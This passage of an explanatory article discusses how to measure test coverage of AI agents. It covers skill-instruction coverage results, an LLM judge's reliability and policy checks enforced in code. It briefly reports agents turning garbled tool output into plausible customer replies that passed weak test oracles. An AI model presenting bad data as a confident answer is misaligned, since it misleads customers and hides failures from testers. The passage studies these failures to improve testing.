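Developers often give agents skills, which are written instructions for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) treat each instruction as a test target. They rewrite the instruction to state when it applies and what the agent must then do. For example, when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas.

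The instruction to use formulas for calculated values is covered whenever the agent adds a calculated value, whether or not it follows the instruction. The agent passes if it writes a formula and fails if it calculates the value in Python and pastes it in. A run in which the agent adds no calculated values leaves the instruction uncovered.

Tan and colleagues extracted 4,283 instructions from the 202 skills in SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks for agents. They ran five combinations of agent and model on every task three times:

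| Model (and agent) | Instructions covered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (OpenHands) | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (OpenHands) | 43.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.1 (OpenHands) | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 38.7% | 52.9% |

For all five agents, the tasks left more than half of the instructions untested. The agents that completed the most tasks did not cover the most instructions. Since all five attempted the same tasks, this comparison doesn't show whether a test suite with higher coverage would expose more failures.

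A language model judged which instructions each run had covered. In a sample of 359 cases, it agreed with people 88.58% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 98% of the time. The judge's error rate of about 11% is larger than the 7-point gap between the highest and lowest coverage in the table, so the ranking of the agents may not be reliable.

The list still helps decide what to do next. An uncovered instruction needs a new task that makes it relevant, and a failed one may need clearer wording. When Tan and colleagues made failed instructions more prominent and reran the failed tasks, an average of 16% of the attempts succeeded. Some might have succeeded without the change, because an agent can fail a task once and complete it the next time.

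Unlike the list of possible paths, the list of instructions is finite. But if a skill is missing an instruction, there is no target for it, just as the drone's tree has no path for a frozen wind sensor.

### Choices that no target covers

Suppose a suite covers all 13 targets in the customer-service program. A customer in seat 12A asks for 21A, and the seat-booking agent moves them to 21B. This run covers the same targets as a correct run. The graph shows that the agent may update seats, but not which seat to choose, whether to ask the customer to confirm, or when to refuse.

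A tester can read the 20% battery threshold in the drone's tree and test on both sides of it. The customer-service program has no such threshold because the model decides when to make each hand-off. Two requests that mean the same thing to a person may go to different agents, so a test that covers a hand-off once does not show which other wordings will trigger it.

The agent can also choose the right tool and still give a wrong answer. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh made the tools return garbled data, the agent sometimes turned it into a plausible reply. These runs passed because the oracle checked only that the agent tried the tool, didn't crash, and replied without showing the customer a raw error message.

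*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that there is no widely accepted way to decide when an agent has been tested enough. Developers choose edge cases from their knowledge of the field, sample some runs, or set an acceptable failure rate for each project. Huo and colleagues want a formal measure that includes tool choices, memory and variation between runs.

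In the meantime, developers can move some decisions from the model into code. If code rejects any seat change that does not match the customer's request form, testers can cover both outcomes of that check, and the test results hold whatever the model produces. In Xiong and colleagues' sample, checks that enforce a policy were the best covered, with tests exercising every outcome of half of them.

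Many agents lack such limits in at least some places where they can act. Dai, Openja and Shin (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* and found that developers mostly check basic functions and restrict high-risk actions, but these measures provide only partial protection.
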